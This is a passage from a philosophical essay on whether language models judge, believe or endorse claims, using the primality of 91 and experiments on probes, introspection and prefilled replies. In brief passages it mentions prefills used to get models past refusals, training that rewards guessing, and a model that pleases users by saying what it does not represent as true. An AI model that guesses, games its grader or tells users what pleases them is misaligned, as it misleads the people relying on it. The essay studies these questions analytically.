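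Giannakidou and Mari write a speaker's confidence in a claim p as μ(p | C ∩ B), where C is her external evidence and B is the set of her own beliefs and preferences. If she considers the evidence reliable, the value is close to 1. They say that ChatGPT has C in the form of text but no B. Worse, it can't check the text against the world, so it has no notion of truth, except perhaps that whatever occurs most often in the data is true. They conclude that it can't judge, believe or lie, though it can mislead people unintentionally.

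The missing B hardly matters for 91. Giannakidou and Mari themselves say that preferences play no role in whether Ariadne has read *War and Peace*. Someone who hates Russian writers can still report truthfully that she has read it. Preferences matter when people argue about whether the novel is a masterpiece, and they can also do damage, as when they lead a conspiracy theorist to ignore the evidence.

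The lack of contact with the world is a better objection to a model that prints "It is raining". Like Shanahan's similar argument, it is weaker for 91, because people find out whether a number is prime by calculating, and a model can write out the same calculation. (Giannakidou and Mari also start from Aristotle's view that only living things have *logos*, the capacity for speech and reason, so they have partly assumed that machines can't judge.)

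### Seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that language models do something different at each one. Some of these differences matter more than others for a judgement about the number 91.

| Fault line | People | Language models | Relevance to 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
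| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text | Doubtful, since nobody perceives 91 |
| Parsing | Make sense of whole situations | Cut text into tokens | Small, if later processing makes up for it |
| Experience | Use memories and learned concepts | Use statistical associations | Large, if associations can't amount to a concept of division |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own | Large, if judging requires caring |
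| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations | None, since division isn't a causal process |
| Metacognition | Notice doubts and errors, and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output | Large, if models can't notice their mistakes |
| Value | Have something at stake | Predict words, with nothing at stake | Large only if Smith is right about stakes |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues state these differences more confidently than their arguments support. A model must produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know". They answer that these words don't express any uncertainty inside the model, but experiments can test this. They also say that a model distinguishes only between more and less likely continuations, not between true and false ones. But a network might work out which answer is true in order to predict which is likely, like the exam pupil who solves the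 problem to satisfy the examiner.

They write that the model "does not care about truth", or about anything else. They say that training in which people rate the model's answers only adjusts its statistical tendencies and makes it behave as if it had preferences.

### Rewarding correct answers

Training on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters like, which may not be true. But developers can also give a model problems with known answers and adjust its weights to make correct answers more probable. If the model is asked whether 91 is prime and only "No" earns a reward, this training strengthens whatever in the network leads to "No". According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan observe that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Calling them indifferent just because their training began with predicting text would repeat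 the redescription fallacy.

A reward for correct answers can still encourage carelessness. Wyatt quotes researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who argue that models make things up because standard training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

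p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, even a wild guess is worth making. If they lose 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The same network could therefore learn to guess when unsure or to admit ignorance, depending on how its developers score its answers.

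Is a model that has learned to get things right in this way doing what the woman on the bus does? The fact that its training came from outside doesn't rule this out. Evolution and upbringing shaped her curiosity too, and evolution favoured whatever helped her ancestors reproduce, not truth for its own sake. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves trace human motives to evolution. Even if training only adjusts statistical tendencies, the model could still be doing what she does, since people learn partly through changes in the strength of the connections between their nerve cells, and some people come to care about the truth.

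But something can be shaped towards the truth without caring about it. A printed table of primes doesn't care about anything, even if generations of editors have corrected every mistake in it. Unlike the table, a model can produce new answers and sometimes correct them. We could tell whether it cares about the truth from what it does when the right answer isn't the one that earns the reward.

A pupil who finds out that the teacher's answer key wrongly lists 91 as prime will write "prime" if she cares only about her marks. If she cares more about giving a true answer, she will write "not prime" and lose a mark. If the key had no mistakes, we couldn't tell from her answers which she cared about more. For the same reason, a model's record of rewards for correct answers doesn't settle whether it has learned to give true answers or only answers that the marker will accept.

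The pupil who writes "prime" to get the mark has still judged that 91 is not prime, because otherwise she wouldn't know that the answer key was wrong. So judging doesn't require her to care about telling the truth, and it doesn't seem to require that she will suffer if she is wrong. It probably does require something like Haugeland's ordinary responsibility. If she accepted that 7 × 13 = 91, understood what "prime" means, and still saw no problem with 91 being prime, it would be hard to say that she had any view about 91.

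## Whether endorsement is more than organised selection

Many objections to machine judgement rely on a short argument, whether or not the critic spells it out:

1. Everything a language model does is selection.
2. Endorsing a claim is not selection.
3. So a language model endorses nothing.

Both premises look plausible, since a model's reply is a series of selected tokens and a tossed coin selects heads or tails without endorsing either. But "everything a model does is selection" is ambiguous. If it means that each step towards the reply only helps to select a token, the argument shows only that no single step is an endorsement. If it means that the model as a whole never does more than select, it assumes what is in dispute.

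### From the steps to the whole

A pupil can find out whether 97 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. No single division shows that 97 is prime, but together they do. Similarly, no nerve cell in the pupil's brain endorses the claim that 97 is prime. Each cell fires or doesn't, depending on the signals it receives. If a whole could do only what its parts do, people couldn't endorse anything either.

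In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call it the "just an X" fallacy to infer that something is just an X because it is an X. One example is the claim that language models are *just* autocomplete, which resembles the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer from this that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it also depicts something.

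A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that models do these things, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he set out to prove. This reply is slightly too hasty, because he could describe the model's behaviour neutrally, as printing certain words in certain circumstances, and say that if prediction explains this behaviour, there is no need to add beliefs. But by the same reasoning, a complete account of how nerve cells produce speech would remove any need to say that people have beliefs.

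None of this shows that models endorse anything. A thousand coin tosses also form a whole, but they don't endorse anything. If selections can ever add up to an endorsement, it must be because of how they are organised.

### The regress of approvers

Developers might try to add endorsement as a separate component that reads each answer and prints "accept" or "reject", as some verifiers do. Suppose the model proposes "No" to the question about 91, and the component prints "accept". Has the system now endorsed the answer?

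The critic will say that "accept" is just one more selected output. If selecting "No" wasn't endorsing it, selecting "accept" isn't either. Another component could approve the word "accept", but the same objection would apply to it, and so on. (Carroll's tortoise caused similar trouble by asking for another premise at every step.)

The regress objection to the extra component is a good one, but it applies to people as well. Suppose a woman's thought that 91 is not prime becomes her own view only when something in her approves it. If that approval has to be approved too, she will never finish making up her mind. People do make up their minds, so something must end the regress. A special act of assent that needs no approval might end it. Understanding a claim might already involve accepting it. Or accepting a claim might consist in how the thinker goes on to use it, so that no separate approval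 is necessary.

### Descartes and Spinoza

René Descartes held in the Fourth Meditation (1641) that the intellect only puts forward ideas, and that a separate act of the will affirms or denies them. Palmer (2009), in *Belief*, explains that Descartes used this to account for error. Because our intellect is limited but our will is not, we can assent to things we don't truly perceive. For example, a man who glances at 91, sees no obvious factor and wrongly declares it prime has assented to something his intellect did not perceive.

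Baruch Spinoza denied that intellect and will are separate. In his *Ethics* (1677), he said that to think of a winged horse is to affirm wings of a horse. Someone with no other ideas would take the horse to be really there, and only an idea that excludes the horse's existence would stop her. On this view, someone who thinks of 91 as prime accepts that it is prime until something changes her mind, such as noticing that 7 × 13 = 91.

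Frege agreed with Descartes that people can grasp a claim without judging it. Lin, in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, notes that Spinoza's view seems to imply that people believe every idea they have. It is hard to see how anyone could then wonder about anything. Spinoza could answer that someone who wonders whether 91 is prime has two ideas, each of which prevents the other from having its usual effect.

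Descartes's view has trouble with the regress. If the will assents for no reason, it is no better than a decoder, which picks a word without being able to distinguish 91 from 97. If it assents because it sees that an idea is clear, it must accept that the idea is clear, and that acceptance needs explaining too. Descartes thought the will cannot help assenting to very clear ideas, but then it seems to add little in the cases where people judge best. Spinoza avoids the regress because his account has no approver, but he has to explain rejection instead.

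### Interrupted readers

The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert used experiments to test this dispute. As Steinberg explains, the "Cartesian" theory is that people understand a claim before they assess it. The "Spinozan" theory is that they accept the claim at first, and that rejecting it comes later and takes more effort. It therefore predicts that interrupting people while they read will make them mistake some false statements for true ones, but won't make them mistake more true statements for false ones.

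Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, reported results of this kind. In one experiment, supposedly about learning the Hopi language, a computer displayed statements such as "A tica is a fox" for eight seconds each, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, the researchers interrupted the subjects as they took this in. Interruption made the subjects more likely to think later that false statements were true, but not that true statements were false.

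Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann describe another experiment from the same paper, in which subjects learned some facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and later had to say whether statements about it were true. They were more likely to say "true" to a false statement if they had speed-read it beforehand.

In a follow-up that Marsh and Yang (2017) describe, subjects acted as judges and read reports of robberies. The researchers told them that statements in black were true and those in red were false. In one report, the false statements made the crime worse, for example by giving the robber a gun, and in the other they made it less serious. Half of the subjects did a second task while reading. These distracted subjects tended to let the false statements influence the sentences they gave, although the colour marked those statements as false.

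Later researchers have challenged the Spinozan interpretation. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, point out that subjects in such studies could answer only "true" or "false". Undecided subjects still had to choose one, so a preference for "true" might reflect guessing rather than belief. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" in the study of model commitment have a similar weakness, because they compare two listed answers and leave out indecision.

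The made-up subject matter may also have affected the results, because nobody knows anything about ticas or glarks that would count against a false statement about them. In *You don't have to believe everything you read* (2009), Richter and colleagues argued that people with relevant background knowledge can check what they read quickly and with little effort. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* likewise describes evidence that people sometimes reject information spontaneously. For example, someone who knows her multiplication tables well may not accept "91 is prime" even for a moment.

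These criticisms make it doubtful that people initially accept everything they understand. But they don't support Descartes's view that accepting an idea takes a separate act of will, because if rejection can be as quick and automatic as acceptance, neither seems to need such an act. The researchers also couldn't observe acceptance directly. They inferred it from how people later used the information, such as to answer a question or sentence a robber.

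### Appropriate selection

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of appropriate selection, and that many intelligence tests measure people's ability to select the right answer. He suggested that intellectual power might be nothing more than the power of appropriate selection, in which case machines could amplify it as engines amplify muscle power. He thought that if a box kept giving correct answers to hard problems, we could hardly deny that it behaved intelligently.

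Ashby's view helps explain how something built from selections could be clever. It doesn't explain endorsement, because whether a selection is appropriate depends on the goal. If an actor's script has him answer "Yes" when asked whether 91 is prime, "Yes" is the appropriate answer, and he selects it without endorsing it.

Functionalists about belief look instead at what a state does once a system has it. On a simple version of their account, a system holds a claim true if it has a state with that content, and the state does three things:

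- It guides inference. The system draws further conclusions from the claim.
- It guides action. The system behaves in ways that make sense if the claim is true.
- It responds to evidence. The system gives up the claim when it has good reason to.

Imagine that a woman wants to lay 91 square tiles in a rectangle with more than one row. If she judges that 91 is not prime, she will infer that this is possible and look for an arrangement. If she judges that 91 is prime, she will buy another tile. If she only supposes, for the sake of argument, that 91 is prime, she may infer that 7 doesn't divide it, but she won't buy a tile. So functionalists can explain the difference between supposing and judging by what the thought is allowed to influence, without adding an act of assent.

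This account also ends the regress, because the system's approval of an answer doesn't itself need to be approved. If nothing in the system uses the word "accept", it is an idle output. But if the system stores accepted answers, reasons from them, acts on them, and drops them when evidence counts against them, then printing "accept" is part of what makes the system hold an answer true.

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) similarly describes human endorsement of a sentence as adopting a policy of using it as a premise in conscious reasoning. A man who has accepted that he should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, will conclude that he shouldn't eat the crackers, and will act on that conclusion. But he also has to decide which premises to endorse and whether to act on his conclusions, and he can't settle all of this by more conscious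 reasoning. Frankish says people ultimately rely on unconscious abilities they share with other animals. If he is right, the regress in people ends in processes that don't endorse anything, which is what critics say about the processes in a machine.

Someone persuaded by the Chinese Room will object that a system could have all the organisation the functional account describes and still understand nothing. The account also has to allow for mistakes. The woman with the tiles may be tired and buy one anyway, and it isn't clear how often she could do so before we should say she doesn't really hold that 91 is not prime.

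### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can identify believers without finding any particular state inside them. Frankish explains that Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that the thing will do what it was built or evolved to do. We take the intentional stance when we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and predict that it will act rationally on them.

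Dennett held that a true believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". A person playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, so they predict its moves by asking what it is trying to do. By Dennett's standard, the success of such predictions is enough for the computer to have beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

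Dennett thought that people should use the intentional stance only if it predicts things they couldn't feasibly predict otherwise, and that they shouldn't ascribe more detailed beliefs than the behaviour supports. Treating a thermostat as having a belief and a desire can be useful, but the thermostat can't distinguish rooms from other things that heat up. Dennett joked that it believes only that the something is too something, not that the room is too hot.

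A printed table of primes doesn't pass this test, because anyone can predict what it will "answer" by looking up the number. A language model is different. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 several questions about where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married. It named the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv, and its other answers in the same conversation implied that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, however, it said the wedding was in Paris.

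One could test a model on 91 in the same way, by checking whether a model that prints "No" also recommends a rectangle to the woman with the tiles and leaves 91 off a list of primes. If it does, then by Dennett's standard we have some reason to say it believes that 91 is not prime. A critic will object that this shows only that the belief is a useful fiction. Dennett replied that people can't draw a non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that it is merely convenient to treat as having them.

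### Inside the network

A functionalist who thinks beliefs are inner states has to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), compared the evidence with five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. An inner state should:

1. carry information about the world;
2. affect what the system does;
3. take part in something like ordinary reasoning;
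4. have relations to other states that mirror the relations between the things they represent; and
5. owe its role to a process of selection, such as evolution.

They think language models meet all five conditions to a considerable degree.

Much of their case concerns Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists described neither the board nor the rules. The researchers trained probes, separate programs designed to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

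This didn't show that the network used the information, since a probe might have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves. So the researchers edited the network's activity to change the board it seemed to represent, and its predicted moves changed to match the edited position. They also withheld about a quarter of the possible games from training, chosen by opening move, and the network did just as well on those.

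Another small network learned to do sums with remainders, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum from its training right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Later it did well on new sums too, because it had developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. This is relevant to 91 because whether 7 divides 91 also depends on a remainder. But the network had learned only these sums, so its success doesn't show that a chatbot works out anything about 91.

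Similar evidence comes from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how it combined separately stored facts in steps to reach an answer, and found that when it wrote verse, it represented rhyming words internally before it began the line. Combining facts in this way is closer to the role that functionalists assign to beliefs, because one represented fact helps to produce another.

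The condition about selection complicates the argument against machines, because on some theories selection is part of what gives an inner state its meaning. On these theories, a toad's inner state represents small moving things because evolution favoured toads with such states. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role for a network, since it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while these adjustments aren't.

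Other reported results are weaker. Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb, and some models that had learned that A is B couldn't state that B is A. Such a model might state that 91 is 7 × 13 but fail to give the product of 7 and 13 when asked.

Someone can also represent a claim without holding it true, as the woman does when she merely supposes that 91 is prime. Goldstein and Levinstein say in a footnote that we might want a model to tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to select what it prints, but they call the evidence for such tags disputed. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have proposed for a belief-like state. The state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable in the same way on different topics, and guide the model's output. Probes that had learned to identify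 true statements did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They seem to have picked up something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence, so they might easily misclassify "91 is not prime".

### Does a model act on what it represents?

On most theories, having beliefs also requires stable enough dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models have these. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. Roughly, someone believes a claim if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if that claim and her other beliefs were true. On this definition, nothing can have beliefs without also having desires.

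Goldstein and Levinstein think a system that only prints text can still act. We wouldn't deny that a person had beliefs just because she did everything by text. They discuss experiments in which models played bargaining games. In one, a player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder, which suggests that its experience in one role affected its strategy in the other.

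Coding agents provide better evidence. They are language models with access to tools, and can break a task into parts, write programs, test them, and try something else when a test fails. If an agent leaves 91 out of a list of primes and then writes a program that relies on the list, it has done more than print its answer. Still, users set these agents' goals, and many agents keep nothing from one session to the next. Several layers of training and instruction also influence what they do, and these may not produce one coherent set of aims.

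Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to say what it wants or believes. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes output things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, a model that answers "No" to one user and "Yes" to another may be lying to one of them.

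That reply can explain almost any inconsistency, so it needs evidence beyond the inconsistent answers. Researchers would have to find a sign that the model represents 91 as not prime even when it prints "Yes".

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nobody really believes a claim unless they can change their mind about it when they get strong evidence against it. This raises a further difficulty for chatbots, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models still learn within a conversation, for instance from examples or corrections. They conclude that what a model represents in its activity during a conversation might count as belief, even if what it stores in its weights doesn't. A model could then believe that 91 is not prime for the length of a conversation, without having believed it beforehand.

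### Cappelen and Dever's Whole Hog

Cappelen and Dever think there is no need to wait for any of this research. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. They start from everyday observations. People ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers it. The rest follows through a chain of connections. Applied to 91, it would go like this:

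1. The model reliably gives correct answers to questions about primes.
2. Anything that does this knows things about primes, such as that 91 is not prime.
3. Anything that knows this also believes it.
4. Answering a question is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.

They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of having beliefs. They are not functionalists, and they don't claim that having beliefs consists in answering questions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, they say, the Chinese Room and similar stories show at most that the evidence could mislead us, which we knew already.

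Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are very good at recognising minds. They would put our reliability well above 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs or that their neighbour has none. They don't think ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people for long. They also don't think a model's silly mistakes are much evidence that it lacks a mind, because children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

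This places the burden of proof where most critics don't want it. Cappelen and Dever are right that we rarely need a theory of mind to recognise a mind, but the 99% figure comes from a world in which nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. We may be less reliable with machines that can converse, just as a birdwatcher who has never misidentified a robin may be fooled by a good mechanical one. Cappelen and Dever respond to a version of this worry by saying that people don't seem to detect minds by outward form, since readers readily ascribe minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But those creatures have minds because their writers gave them minds, so readers can't be wrong about them in the way we might be wrong about ChatGPT.

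The step from reliable answers to knowledge also depends on what counts as answering. If a table of primes answers questions, reliable answers don't guarantee knowledge, since a table knows nothing. If it doesn't, because answering requires understanding, anyone who says that ChatGPT answers questions is already assuming much of what the sceptic denies.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish agrees that models have many beliefs, and by "believing" something he means taking it to be true. But he gives them only one basic desire. The simplest interpretation of a chess computer is that it just wants to play chess, since it doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. In his view, language models similarly want to play a single-player game he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the user asks for something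 else, such as a story.

On this account, a model prints "No" because it believes that 91 is not prime, believes that saying so is a good move, and wants to make good moves. It isn't trying to inform the user, and Frankish denies that it asserts anything, because he thinks a model has no needs that communication would help it satisfy. He therefore separates judging from asserting, which Frege's account places in sequence. The model takes a claim to be true and then says it without asserting it.

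Frankish considers the objection that the system's beliefs are only about sentences. It may believe that the sentence "91 is not prime" is a good one to use, but have no belief about 91. Frankish suspects that describing the system this way would predict exactly the same behaviour as saying it believes that 91 is not prime. If so, his approach treats the two descriptions as different ways of saying the same thing. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states could still hope to find a difference.

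He also thinks models have the machinery of explicit reasoning but lack the unconscious abilities that make it useful to people. He compares them to a penthouse with no lower floors. A model can print premises and conclusions, but he says it does nothing further with them. It therefore has beliefs in the undemanding sense without endorsing claims as people do.

This description was reasonable for a chatbot that only printed text, but it fits coding agents less well. Frankish ascribes richer desires to people because what they say is connected with so much else they do. An agent's words are also connected with its actions, since it may print a plan, carry it out and change it after a failed test. By his standard, this gives us some reason to ascribe more to agents than a wish to chat. It doesn't give them the biological needs that he thinks guide human endorsement, but probably nobody needs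 those to endorse a claim about 91.

### Judging to a degree

Goldstein and Levinstein note that systems can meet their conditions to different degrees. A Roomba robot vacuum meets some of them slightly, and a language model meets them much better. There may be no exact point at which a system's inner processes resemble ordinary reasoning enough to count as representing anything.

The same could be true of judgement. This is different from being more or less confident. A model might give "No" a probability of 0.99 and make no use of the answer afterwards, while a woman who is only fairly sure that 91 is not prime might plan her whole floor around it. The functional account suggests comparing how far the claim reaches into what each of them does:

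| | Draws conclusions from it | Acts on it | Gives it up for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed table of primes | No | No | No, though its editors can correct it |
| Pupil who memorised it for a test | Rarely | Only in the test | Perhaps only if the teacher corrects her |
| Chatbot that only prints text | Often | Only in its replies | Sometimes, but it may also give in to bad reasons |
| Coding agent | Often | Yes, within its task | Often, for instance after a failed test, though it may keep nothing afterwards |
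| Woman with the tiles | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Judging need not be all or nothing, even though Frege's judgement stroke is either there or not. A person can write the stroke and still hold the claim only in part. The memorising pupil writes "91 is not prime" in the test, then includes 91 in a list of primes that she makes at home. There may be no better answer to whether she *really* judges that 91 is not prime than a description of what she does in each case.

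The rows also don't form a single scale. A chatbot may draw far more conclusions from "91 is not prime" than the pupil does, yet drop the claim as soon as a user disagrees. The pupil may stick to the claim without knowing why it is true. Neither clearly judges more than the other.

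## Tests of whether models treat answers as their own

Many systems let the person who sends a question also write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers call this text a prefill, and people often use it to get a model to go along with requests it would otherwise refuse. A prefill can also make a chatbot appear to have said that 91 is prime. A woman who found "91 is prime" in her notes might protest that she never wrote it. Can a model do something similar, and would that be a sign that it has views of its own?

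### Disowning a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models, which are made by his employer, Anthropic, treat answers as their own. He showed a model a sentence, such as "Bees buzzed around the flowering cherry tree", and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

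A model could get this right by rereading the sentence about the bees and working out, as any reader could, that "bread" is an unlikely reply. Or it could use some trace of what it had been about to say. For each token, a network computes numbers called activations, which its later calculations can use. The activations on the sentence about the bees may already indicate which word the model would say next.

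Lindsey forged this trace. He had the model read a request to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. This left a pattern that stands, roughly, for bread. He then ran the original conversation again and added the pattern to the activations on the sentence. The text hadn't changed, so rereading it would still have shown that "bread" was an odd reply. But now the model was more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread". In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 even invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it because it was so far-fetched. (Lindsey didn't count this as disowning the word, so his measure includes some half-hearted acceptances.)

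He repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to the disturbance, he compared the results with those from injecting the pattern for some other word. Adding the matching pattern only after the prefill, on the question about whether it was an accident, didn't have a similar effect, so it mattered that the pattern was there before the word. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

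Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The injection had the largest effect on Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of them, and a smaller effect on many of the others. In a related experiment, he told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and they never reported one when he injected nothing.

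Other researchers have partly replicated this related experiment in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes signs of detection in the probabilities of one such model, Qwen-32B, although its printed answers were denials by default. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remains after several controls.

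Jefferson wanted a machine that would know it had written its sonnet. Someone who thinks machines can judge may say that Opus 4.1 has a rudimentary form of this knowledge, because its answer about "bread" depends partly on its own state before the word appeared. But Lindsey thinks real introspection also requires the model to represent its state *as* its own, for example as a thought about bread, and he says he hasn't shown this directly.

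A sceptic can add that "bread" isn't a claim, so it can't be judged true. A model might fully intend to say "bread" and still not hold anything true.

### What I would say and what is true

Lindsey thinks that to disown a prefilled word, a model has to estimate how likely it was to produce that word. This estimate is about the model, not about what the word refers to. If "Yes" were prefilled after "Is 91 prime?" and the model then called it an accident, this might mean only that the model had been unlikely to print "Yes", not that it had judged "Yes" false.

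People can recognise an answer as their own without believing it. Suppose a man finds an unsigned exam paper in a drawer, with the answer "91 is prime". He used to make mistakes like this, so he concludes that the paper is his, but he doesn't believe that 91 is prime. He then finds a proof that he could never have thought of. He is sure that somebody else wrote it and, after checking it, that its conclusion is true. Both times he is right about how likely he was to write the words, but this doesn't settle whether he believes them.

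Likelihood isn't even a reliable guide to authorship. The imaginary model from the earlier example prints "Yes" in 27 runs out of 100. If it labeled low-probability answers as someone else's and high-probability answers as its own, it would mislabel every "Yes" it had generated and every "No" that someone else had written for it.

Asking a model directly whether it wrote an answer has the same limitation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models had to say whether their earlier replies were "me" or "not me". The man could truthfully answer "me" about the exam paper.

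Still, what a person would say is usually good evidence of what she thinks. If a careful mathematician says "I would never have written that", she probably disagrees with it. The same could be true of a model trained to answer correctly. To find out, researchers could prefill "Yes, 91 is prime", inject a matching pattern, and ask the model whether it meant to say that and whether 91 tiles can form a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. If the injection changed only the first answer, the model would have accepted the words as its own without reasoning from them.

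### Confidence after its own words

A model might also recognise its own text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in how certain a network is about the next token. They measured its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ P(i) ln P(i)

Here P(i) is the probability of token i, ln is the natural logarithm, and entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as the network spreads probability over more tokens. It is 0.58 nats when "No" has probability 0.73 and "Yes" has 0.27, and 0.06 nats when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

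Overall, the researchers found that entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had generated itself (on-policy text) than on other text. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But chat replies and web pages differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

For a fairer comparison, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky, and then measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the result were due to one model writing more predictable prose than the others, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

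The effect was much smaller in comparisons of this kind. Models with about 70 billion parameters had an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats on their own text, while models with about 2 billion had almost none. Base models, which have had only pretraining, showed essentially no effect. The researchers could follow how the effect developed during the training of one model, OLMo-3. After training on sample replies, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. It spread to other text after training on preferences between replies, and grew after training on problems with checkable answers. The researchers were surprised that the first two stages were enough, because neither requires a model to learn from replies it generates during training.

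Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is −ln P, where P is the probability that the network gave it beforehand. In the example, "No" has a surprise of 0.31 and "Yes" 1.31, and on average the surprise equals the entropy, 0.58. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and found roughly this relationship:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropy before and after the token, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. Since a is positive, the network tends to become more certain after an unsurprising "No" than after a surprising "Yes". In chats, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the activations in a direction that represents high surprise, entropy rose, which suggests that surprise is one of the causes of the change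 in entropy.

To the extent that surprise explains the effect, the text only needs to contain few tokens that the network didn't expect, and the network doesn't need to represent the text as its own. False sentences can be as predictable as true ones. A model that regularly mistook 91 for a prime might continue very confidently after printing "91 is prime". So low entropy can't show that a model holds its answer true, although it is evidence that a model doesn't treat its own replies just like any other text.

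Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether Llama could report that someone had prefilled its answer, after telling it there was a 50% chance of this. In one case, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its reply with "Haggis is". The model finished the reply and then gave a verdict on whether it contained a prefill.

They also replaced the stored activations on the user's question with those from a question that asked specifically about haggis, so that the prefill fitted what the model had supposedly planned to say. Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was 0.16 for one topic and less than 0.01 for the rest. Swaps in the other direction made the model report a prefill when there wasn't one, for all eight topics they tried.

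The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The part of the swap that involved surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. So Llama's ability to report that somebody else wrote part of the answer does not come from whatever makes it more certain when it continues its own text.

This gives some support to the view that a model can compare what it said with what it planned to say. But it doesn't fit Rödl's view of judgement, on which people know what they judge in the act of judging it, because Llama seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on its answer.

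The reasons Llama gives for its verdicts may not be the real ones. In one published example, its stated reason was that the opening was a bit more poetic than its usual tone. But the swaps suggest that such verdicts depend on whether the answer matches the stored plan.

### A single direction for "good" and "true"

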